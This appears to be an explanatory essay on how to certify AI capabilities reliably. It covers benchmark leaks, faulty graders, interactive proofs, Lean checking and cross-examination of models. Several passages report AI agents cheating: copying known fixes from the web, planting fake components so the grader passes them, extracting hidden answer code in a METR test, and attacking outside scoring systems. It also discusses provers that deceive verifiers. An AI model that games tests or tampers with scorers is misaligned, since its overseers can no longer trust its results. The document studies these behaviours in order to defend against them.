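Leaks have badly damaged SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark of 500 real bug reports from public software projects. The model writes a fix for each bug, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. OpenAI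 had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

A model may also look up the answer during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had found the known fix, usually on the public web, instead of working it out. When Jain removed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding model and promotes its own private benchmark, so the company has an interest in such findings.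 However, the score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Claude's score fell by much less than the share of fixes it had looked up, which suggests that it could have solved most of those tasks unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another frontier model. That model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. A pass obtained with outside help therefore does not show whether the model has the ability.

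What counts as outside help depends on the claim. A programmer may use the web at work, and an evaluator who wants to know how well a model does with web access should allow it. The claim is then about the model together with the web, and the tasks still need to be ones whose solutions aren't already online.

### Guessing and faulty graders

Guessing matters most in multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that can answer 47% of the questions and guesses on the rest will get about 60% right. To certify that a model can answer more than 60% without guessing, the evaluator has to show that it gets more than 70% right, which raises the exact pass mark on 100 questions from 72 to 81. Even this assumes that the model picks at random on the others. A model that can rule out some of the wrong options will score higher, so tests that require a full answer are safer.

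A faulty grader can reject good answers or accept bad ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mostly found faults of the first kind. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, usually tests that required details missing from the task description. Such faults can make an evaluation understate a model's ability, but not overstate it.

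The second kind is more dangerous for a lower-bound claim. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Engineers reviewed 286 tasks that an automatic filter had picked out, and they most often chose this as the main fault in tasks making up 9.4% of the full benchmark. OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%. The true share could be higher, because the engineers did not review the remaining tasks. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

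One cautious remedy is to count every pass on a suspect task as a failure. If ten of the 100 tasks have weak tests, the model must then get 72 of the other 90 right. Another is to repair or remove such tasks, as Dan and colleagues did with 480 of 731, leaving 642. In one task they removed, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache (temporary storage), so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. They also checked that the known solution passed and an empty answer failed on every remaining task. An evaluator can run the same two checks on almost any automatic grader, but a grader that passes them may still accept a half-finished solution.

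### Tampering with the scorer

A model that acts as an agent can sometimes change the grader itself. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the grader ran on the same virtual machine the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without editing any of the program, by interfering with software the grader relied on. In their own runs, some agents could not download a component they needed and made a fake one instead. Their answers passed on the machine containing the fake, but failed when the researchers copied only the submitted changes to a clean machine. An agent could also hide a fake component inside the submitted changes, so the researchers search for those separately.

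With these protections, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining tasks. The model could still recall fixes from its training data, because the projects published them before the developers trained the models. The score is therefore strong evidence that the model can produce these particular fixes, but weaker evidence that it would do as well on unfamiliar programs.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test attacked outside systems, apparently to learn how they were scored, according to an investigation by the research organisation METR. A month earlier, METR had published a case in which cheating made a test result hard to interpret. The test measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. It has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's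 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The time horizon then depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
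|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, and there is a good reason to do so for a lower-bound claim: an attempt in which the model cheated is no evidence that it could have done the task honestly. Discarding these attempts can inflate the score, because it removes tasks that the model may have cheated on precisely because it could not do them. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 40 and fails 10, its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if cheating counts as success, and 83% (50 out of 60) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating.

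Even the lowest figure is too high if METR missed any cheating, because the missed cases would have counted as honest successes. A clean machine and a separate grader are better than searching transcripts, because they stop many kinds of cheating without anyone having to recognise them.

### Drawing information from a judge

In the tests described so far, the model receives a task and returns an answer. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives only part of the information it needs and must get the rest from a judge that has the answer. In one experiment, the model has to explain a strange story. It has 20 rounds, and in each it can ask a yes-or-no question or propose an explanation. The judge answers questions only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant", and marks each proposed explanation as correct or incorrect.

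None of the six models in the study explained any of the 46 stories without asking questions, which suggests that they had not memorised the explanations and could not guess them from the stories. With questions, the best model, Gemini-3-flash, explained 30.4% and the worst 4.3%. But the sample is small. Even if the stories were selected at random, a score of 30.4% on 46 stories would support a minimum success rate of only about 8% by Hoeffding's inequality.

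Interaction can also weaken the conclusion, because the judge's replies help the model. Yue and colleagues used the same method with 52 hard mathematics problems. In one example, a model proposed six conjectures. The judge rejected the first four and confirmed the other two, and the model based its answer on the last one without having to prove it. This shows that the model can solve the problem with help from someone who knows the solution, but not that it can solve it alone. If a judge were willing to say whether the answer was larger than a given number, a model could find any whole number up to 500,000 by halving the range 19 times, then submit it in the last round without doing any mathematics.

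The judge in these experiments was a language model, and the choice of model affected the scores. Gemini-3-flash solved between 59.6% and 69.2% of the mathematics problems, depending on which model acted as judge. In a third experiment, on building web pages, one model scored 57 with one set of judging models and 31 with another. The ranking of the tested models stayed fairly stable, but certifying a fixed success rate requires the scores to be stable too.

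These experiments do not prove a limit on how often a model without the ability can pass, although Yue and colleagues call them "interactive proofs". In the pen test, the examiner's coin gave the system no help and made the right answer unpredictable, so every round strengthened the conclusion. A judge that has the solution, however, reveals part of it with each useful reply. This kind of interaction is useful for testing whether a model asks good questions, but new tasks and a separate grader give stronger evidence that it can solve problems unaided.

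## Proofs that let a weak evaluator check a strong system's answers

When nobody has answered a question, an evaluator has no answer key but can ask the model to prove its answer, because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. Checking by hand still takes experts. OpenAI reported a model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Having a program check the proof is simpler.

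### Checking a proof with Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a mathematical statement and its proof in full detail. A small, trusted part of Lean checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so the soundness error is zero unless the checker has a bug.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean will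 reject any proof that depends on a wrong sign, which a human reader can easily miss.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the more than half of the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had avoided this problem in August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean proof for every result. Formalising and verifying a proof can take little extra work. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

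Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to read that statement to check that it means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept a trivial proof that writes each even number $n$ as $1+(n-1)$, which would not establish the conjecture. Other errors can be harder to spot. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, $3-5$ equals 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician expects. A model that is trying to pass has an incentive to exploit such errors. The evaluator should therefore settle the formal statement before the model starts on the proof, and check afterwards that the proof adds no assumptions.

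### Checking a sum without adding it up

Lean has to check the whole proof, and some claims have no known proof short enough for that. For example, a model might state the sum of a formula over every setting of 50 yes-or-no variables. There are about 1.1 quadrillion settings, far too many for the evaluator to add up. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, lets the evaluator test the claim with 50 short questions.

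Two variables are enough to show how it works. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts, so 107 is the same as 6. The formula is

$$g(x,y)=2x+xy,$$

and the prover claims that its values for $x$ and $y$ in $\{0,1\}$ add up to 5. The four values are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the claim is true.

In round one, the prover adds up over $y$ only and leaves $x$ as an unknown:

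$$s_1(x)=g(x,0)+g(x,1)=2x+3x=5x.$$

The prover sends this expression to the verifier, who checks that $s_1(0)+s_1(1)=0+5$ matches the claimed total. The verifier then draws a random number between 0 and 100, say 7, and computes $s_1(7)=35$. The prover must now defend the claim that $g(7,0)+g(7,1)=35$, which has only one variable left.

In round two, the prover sends

$$s_2(y)=g(7,y)=14+7y.$$

The verifier checks that $s_2(0)+s_2(1)=14+21=35$, draws another random number, say 3, and computes $s_2(3)=35$, which equals the earlier sum only by coincidence. It then computes $g(7,3)=14+21=35$ from the original formula. This matches $s_2(3)$, so the verifier accepts.

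Now suppose that the prover claims a total of 6. It cannot send $5x$, because $5x$ gives a total of 5. The verifier rejects anything that is not a straight line, so the prover has to send another line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as $4x+1$. Two different lines agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at $x=1$. If the verifier draws 1, the prover's next claim will be true, so the prover can defend that claim honestly and the verifier won't catch the false total. If the verifier draws 7, the prover's line gives 29, while the true value is 35.

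The prover must then defend the false claim that $g(7,0)+g(7,1)=29$. It might send $14+y$, which passes the check because $14+15=29$. This line agrees with the true one, $14+7y$, only at $y=0$. At the challenge $y=3$, the prover's line gives 17, but the verifier computes $g(7,3)=35$ and rejects.

Whatever lines the prover sends, it has at most one lucky number out of 101 in each round. Its chance of surviving is therefore at most

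$$\frac{1}{101}+\frac{1}{101}=\frac{2}{101},$$

or just under 2%. The prover must send its line before it learns the challenge. If it knew in advance that the first challenge would be 7, it could send $36x+86$, which has the required total of 6 and also takes the true value, 35, at $x=7$. It could then answer honestly for the rest of the exchange and never be caught.

If the formula has $v$ variables, each raised to at most the power $d$, and arithmetic is done modulo a prime $p$, the chance of error is at most $vd/p$. For 50 variables, $d=1$ and $p=2^{61}-1$, that is about one in 46 quadrillion. The verifier checks 50 lines and evaluates the formula once.

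### IP = PSPACE and the cost of an honest prover

Sum-check works on formulas made of additions and multiplications, and logical formulas can be written that way too. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, "not $x$" becomes $1-x$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These expressions give the right answers when the variables are 0 or 1, and they also have values at other numbers, such as 7, which the random challenges use.

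Building on this idea, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a verifier can check a prover's claims in a reasonable amount of time by interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A computer can try every line of play, reusing the same memory, but the search may take longer than the age of the universe. Shamir's theorem implies that a much slower computer could still check a prover's claim about who wins.

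An honest prover in the classic protocol has to do this search itself. With 100 variables there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ settings, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years to finish. No real model could therefore act as the honest prover, even though the theorem limits what a dishonest one could get away with.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solved this problem for many ordinary computations. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, the honest prover does only moderately more work than the computation itself requires, and the verifier does far less. Their protocol arranges the computation's simple operations in layers, and the prover justifies its result one layer at a time. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers, so a computation with a billion operations in a thousand layers takes little work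 to check. The soundness limit holds even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power.

### Why human judgement gets in the way

These protocols require the verifier to have the whole computation as a mathematical formula, but many tasks for AI systems also depend on human judgement. Suppose that $g(0)$ and $g(1)$ record whether a lawyer would accept two passages of a contract. At the end of sum-check, the verifier would need a value such as $g(7)$, but there is no passage 7 for the lawyer to judge. The verifier could compute $g(7)$ by extending a line through $g(0)$ and $g(1)$, but only after asking the lawyer about both passages. With 10,000 passages, the verifier would in general need all 10,000 opinions.

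In the theory, the lawyer is an oracle, a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. A proof method relativises if it still works when the prover and the verifier both have access to any oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. In *How to Avoid Debate*, a machine-learning paper presented at ICML, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote AISI's alignment team as claiming that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. One remedy is to have a second system argue against the first, but that requires assumptions about how the two systems compare and what they are trying to do. Chen and colleagues instead look for a protocol with one system.

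These proofs cannot cover every task, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no efficient method can. To see why, suppose a contract is sound only if the lawyer would accept all 10,000 passages, and the model lies about one of them. A verifier who asks the lawyer about 200 passages has a 2% chance of finding the lie, and would have to ask about 9,900 of them for a 99% chance.

### Spot checks on a robust computation

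Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that its result stays the same whenever someone changes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers. A changed answer may lead to different later questions, but only the deliberate changes count towards $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that a long program consults the lawyer 10,000 times, combines the answers, and accepts or rejects the contract, and that it is 1%-robust. The model claims that the program accepts. The simplest protocol in the paper then runs as follows:

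1. The model runs the program and records all 10,000 questions and answers. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of this list, after which it can no longer change an entry without detection.
2. The model proves that it has a list that matches the fingerprint and makes the program accept. A cryptographic protocol published by Joe Kilian in 1992 keeps this proof short, so the verifier doesn't read the list.
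3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon=200$ entries at random, and the model reveals them along with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. The verifier puts the same 200 questions to the lawyer and accepts only if all the answers agree.

The fingerprint comes from a hash tree. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The model hashes each entry, then hashes the codes in pairs, and continues until a single code, the fingerprint, remains. To reveal one entry out of 10,000, it needs to supply only about 14 other codes.

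If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most

$$0.99^{200}\approx 13\%.$$

If at most 1% of the entries are false, robustness guarantees that the program would give the same result with the lawyer's true answers, so the model's claim is right. Chen and colleagues state a soundness error of one half for this protocol, well above the 13% here. Checking 700 entries would reduce the 13% to below 0.1%.

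For a simple count, the evaluator could sample passages and ask the lawyer about them without the model's help. The protocol is useful when the program does a lot of computation on the answers, because the model carries it out and the verifier doesn't have to repeat it.

The paper has three other protocols. In the table, $d$ is the number of stages when later questions depend on earlier answers, and the growth rates leave out logarithmic factors.

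| Setting | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions independent of earlier answers | Any prover | Grow with $1/\varepsilon$ | Grow with the number of layers |
| Robust, questions in $d$ stages | Any prover | Grow with $d/\varepsilon$ | Grow with $d$ times the number of layers |
| Robust, with cryptography | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | $2/\varepsilon$ | A constant number |
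| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | 1 | Grow with the logarithm of the input length |

Protocols that are sound against any prover require more work from the verifier. Part of its work grows with $\varepsilon$ times the number of oracle questions, so a more tolerant computation needs fewer spot checks but more of this other work.

A low-degree polynomial is a formula without high powers. One random query is enough because two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points. Any database can be written as such a polynomial, but the verifier must be able to query it at points that correspond to no entry in the database. Computing a value at one of these points generally requires every entry, and human judgement has no values there.

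Robustness is a demanding assumption. Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. That rule is not robust, because one bad passage changes the result. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when people make occasional honest mistakes. But if three lawyers judge each of 10,000 passages, a model can hide one bad passage by falsifying two of the 30,000 answers. Spot checks are even less likely to find those two than one false answer in 10,000. Chen and colleagues leave a theory of useful redundancy to later work.

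An honest model could also have trouble passing, because the protocol assumes that the model can consult the same oracle as the verifier. In practice, it would often have to predict what the lawyer will say. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, it will get all 200 checks right only 13% of the time. Allowing a few mismatches would help an honest model pass, but it would also help a dishonest one.

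Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they do not know which realistic tasks are robust enough. Their verifier also needs a description of the whole computation, even if it is too weak to run the computation itself. This excludes tasks that people can't specify as a procedure, including many for which they would most like to rely on a stronger system.

### Using a program to check itself

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a related method, called program checking, in the late 1980s. A checker tests a program's answer to one question by running the same program on further questions. It must accept the answer if the program is always right, and reject it with high probability if that answer is wrong.

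For example, if a program claims that two graphs are different, the checker can run the coin-toss test for graphs on the program itself, asking each time whether the renumbered copy is the same as the first graph. The program only has to be able to answer more questions of the same kind.

The method assumes a fixed program whose answers don't depend on what the checker asked before. With a language model, the evaluator would have to start a new session for each question and keep the model unchanged. Checkers also exist only for problems with a suitable structure, and nobody has one for ordinary questions in English.

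### Models trained to give proofs

A model that gives correct answers may not be able to prove them. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) therefore train what they call Self-Proving models to convince a fixed verifier that their answers are correct.

Greatest common divisors make a simple example. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, a model could answer 6 and add the multipliers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that

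$$3\times30-2\times42=6.$$

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. No model can get a wrong answer past this verifier. A badly trained model may fail to find the multipliers, but then the verifier rejects its answer.

Amit and colleagues relax only completeness. The model has to prove its answers on most questions from a given distribution, while soundness holds for every question and every prover. This is a much stronger guarantee than an accuracy score, because a model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about the one question a user cares about, and the score doesn't show whether it is. However, someone has to design a verifier for each kind of problem.

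Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier as well. In their neural interactive proofs, the verifier and prover are both neural networks that learn how to question and answer each other. They train by playing a game in which the verifier's loss is its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest error rate on any false claim. The prover does better the more readily the verifier accepts, whether the claim is true or false. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, if a problem has an interactive proof, its valid interactive proofs are exactly the approximate solutions of this game when the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then chooses its best reply.

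The theorem gives a good reason to play this game, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution. Training normally reduces average error on a finite set of examples, while soundness concerns the worst case over all possible claims and provers. Hammond and Adam-Day show that good average performance can be enough under certain regularity conditions, but these do not always hold.

The researchers tested the approach on two tasks, one of which was to decide whether two graphs are the same. For this task they used 10,000 random graphs of about ten points each and small networks whose ability they could control. When the verifier could exchange several messages with one prover, it learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement. The researchers point to a simple strategy that works here, in which the verifier picks a point in one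 graph and asks the prover for a similar point in the other. This strategy requires a verifier that can ask questions. The benefit was greatest for verifiers that were too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn how to use the prover.

The other task was to judge whether a Python program met its specification. For each coding problem, the researchers took two correct solutions written by humans and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, put a subtle bug into one of them. The median change was seven characters. They used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the stronger GPT-4o as the prover, and trained both for eight rounds on exchanges in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. With either one prover or two working together, the verifier was about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

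To measure worst-case performance, the researchers ran each test item ten times and counted the items that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the verifier trained alone. But some of the gain in accuracy may have come from a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate when the researchers changed the training so that the correct label sometimes replaced the verifier's guess.

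Hammond and Adam-Day caution that the strong results of complexity theory do not apply to trained systems, and that their work should not be taken as a guarantee of safety. In the greatest-common-divisor example, an evaluator can read the proof and see that no prover will ever fool the verifier. With a trained verifier, the evaluator knows only how often particular provers have fooled it so far. If the verifier rejects all 1,000 false claims in a test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3% for claims and arguments of the same kind, but a stronger prover may produce arguments of a different kind.

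Suppose a trained verifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the arguments a prover can generate. A prover with a copy of the verifier can search until it finds one of these and present only that one. Such a search doesn't help in sum-check, because the challenge is random and comes after the prover has committed to an answer. An evaluator can still use trained systems to look for errors or write proofs, but a fixed verifier should make the final decision where one exists.

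### From a right answer to an ability

When such a verifier accepts, the evaluator can conclude that this answer is right, up to the soundness error, but not that the model found it unaided or would get the next one right. After OpenAI's August release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas from the literature without properly citing them. Proofs that do this can still be entirely correct, but they are weaker evidence that the model can come up with new ideas.

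The October release doesn't give a success rate either. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and published 372 families of related results. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the problems itself. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the results would show that the model can find problems it is able to solve, which in Bellare and Goldreich's terms is weaker than solving problems someone else gives it.

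To certify a general ability, the evaluator needs the same precautions as in a test with an answer key. The proof replaces the key, so the evaluator can now include problems that they could not solve themselves. They also have to allow for the soundness error. Suppose a model can solve at most 60% of the tasks and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 2/101. The model's chance of passing any one task is then at most

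$$0.6+0.4\times\frac{2}{101}\approx 60.8\%.$$

On 100 tasks, the pass mark for a 1% chance of a false certificate rises from 72 to 73.

Failing a test that requires proofs is even weaker evidence of inability than failing an ordinary test. The model may be hiding its ability, but it may also know the right answer and be unable to prove it. An evaluator could separate answering from proving by also scoring answers without proofs, on tasks whose solutions the evaluator already knows. If a model often answers correctly but rarely proves its answers, it can solve the tasks, and the proof requirement would have hidden that ability.

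## Cross-examining one system with a weaker questioner

Many useful answers have no formal proof. A model might explain why a laboratory experiment failed or argue that a contract protects the buyer, and no program can check either argument line by line. A verifier can still question the model about its answer, as a lawyer questions a witness, and look for replies that are false or contradict each other. The verifier can be a person or a weaker model that the evaluator trusts.

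The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the claim in writing. If the model changes its answer, start a new review.
2. Ask the model to break its argument into sub-claims that someone can check one at a time.
3. Question the sub-claims, usually beginning with the least convincing.
4. Compare the replies with each other and with any outside facts.
5. Accept the claim if it passes enough checks, reject it if a check fails, and abstain if the questioning settles nothing.

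Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a model that draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no clashes. The organiser sees that a speaker, Lee, appears twice and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The model has to point to a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, so the organiser rejects the claim. One clash is enough to reject a schedule, but accepting a schedule is harder because the checks that passed may all have missed its only clash.

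### Early experiments

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of questioning for language models. An examiner model reads another model's claim and writes questions about it. It can then ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it calls the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

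The examiner had no answer key, and in two of the three pairings it was the same model it questioned, with different instructions. On one set of trivia questions, a majority vote over three examinations caught 72.1% of GPT-3's wrong answers, while asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught 19.8%. About one in six of the answers the examiner rejected was right. Without follow-up questions, the share of errors caught fell by 6 to 7 percentage points across four question sets. In 9% to 15% of cases the examiner gave no clear verdict, and the researchers counted these as rejections.

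Those errors were honest mistakes. In another experiment, the researchers prompted the models to give false answers, and a single examination caught 66% to 98% of these answers, depending on the model and the question set. However, the models were instructed only to answer questions about their claim during the examination, not to defend it, so a truthful reply could expose the false answer.

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a later attempt to improve the questions. It extracts short statements from a model's explanation and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each with the answer the model must give to remain consistent. Its best version produced a good question with the correct expected answer in 45% of attempts. Another 30% produced no usable output, which a program can detect, and the remaining 25% produced a poor question. A language model writing the questions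 alone succeeded in at most 38% of attempts.

Other methods look for signs of lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes asking a suspected liar unrelated follow-up questions, and *DECOR* (2026) uses only the text of a reply to analyse how it distorts the facts. Both methods depend on lying leaving recognisable traces. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench*, standard detectors often fail on new kinds of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

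### Why a consistent liar passes

Contradictions can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies this idea to chess programs that play better than people and to forecasts of future events. The evaluator needs a property $P$ of the questions and a property $Q$ of the answers, both of which a person can check. Whatever the right answers $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ to the questions $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ may be, they must satisfy

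$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(y_1, y_2, \ldots).$$

For example, the probabilities that a candidate will win and will not win an election must add up to 100%. If a model gives 70% and 45%, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the evaluator can't tell which.

But wrong answers can satisfy the same conditions. If the model's real estimates are 70% and 30% but it reports 40% and 60%, the reported numbers still add up to 100% and pass the check. A dishonest model can pass any number of such checks by answering every question from one coherent false story. Asking each question in a new session makes this harder, because the model can't look back at its earlier replies, but it can still follow a simple rule, such as moving 30 points from one outcome to the other.

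Even an honest model can give wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Cohen and colleagues studied examinations in which the examiner had accepted a false claim, and in about 80% of them the model had also given false answers to the examiner's questions. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, but the model's two statements are consistent because they both describe a cube.

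Sum-check catches false totals because the verifier finishes by evaluating the original formula itself. Cross-examination needs a similar check, so at least some questions should have answers the evaluator can check against a record, a calculation or an experiment. A model telling a false story must then either answer one of those questions falsely or find a story that agrees with every fact the evaluator can check.

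### Prover-verifier deliberation

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a fuller version of the procedure in May, which they call prover-verifier deliberation. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five sub-claims and a short argument. The verifier, usually a smaller model, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest sub-claim. If the verifier has not reached a verdict after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection. They treat an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

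In one exchange, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked how to design a quick diagnostic kit for a retrovirus, whose genes consist of RNA. Sonnet correctly chose to sequence a DNA copy of its RNA and develop a real-time PCR test, which detects a virus by multiplying its genetic material. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, objected that some machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet replied that copying RNA into DNA was still the standard, validated method for diagnostic kits, and Haiku accepted. Neither model looked up what laboratories do, so Haiku relied on its own knowledge and Sonnet's reply.

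The researchers used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder and covers many more subjects. In September, Zhang and colleagues separated the results by whether the prover's first answer was right. In the table, "accepted" means the verifier accepted an answer the prover had never changed.

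| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 93.5% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) | 97.6% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 97.3% |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 15.2% |
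| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) | 59.0% |

With the first two pairs, the verifier's acceptance was informative about whether an answer was right. The Gemini pair looks just as good in the last column, but 96% of the prover's first answers were right, and the verifier accepted three of the eight wrong ones. Eight cases are too few to estimate the error rate reliably. An evaluator who saw only the 97.3% would not know whether the verifier could catch a false answer.

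On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. That difference may be due to chance, but Haiku's approval was clearly no reason to trust an answer. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not judge. The stronger pair did much better, though it still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. The May paper reports a small benefit on HLE for a sixth pair, Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues leave out that figure because the records do not show whether the prover changed its answers.

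Results also vary between runs. In the main results of *Trust but Verify* for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, 77% of answers were accepted, and 84.2% of those were right. In the appendix run shown in the table above, 54.5% were accepted, and 93.5% of those were right.

Asking Sonnet the same question eight times worked about as well on GPQA as cross-examination. Sonnet gave the same answer every time on 142 of the 198 questions, and 12 of those 142 answers were wrong. In one of the runs with Haiku as verifier, cross-examination withheld approval from 8 of the 12, catching errors that repetition had missed. Repetition also does not protect against a model that lies, since such a model can give the same wrong answer eight times.

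### Provers told to deceive

The accuracy figures in the last column depend on the prover's honesty. If a prover lied on every question, every answer the verifier accepted would be wrong, even if it accepted only a few. Sedoc and colleagues say they assume an honest prover, one that defends its real best answer. An evaluator who can't assume this needs to know how often the verifier accepts a false claim from a prover trying to deceive it.

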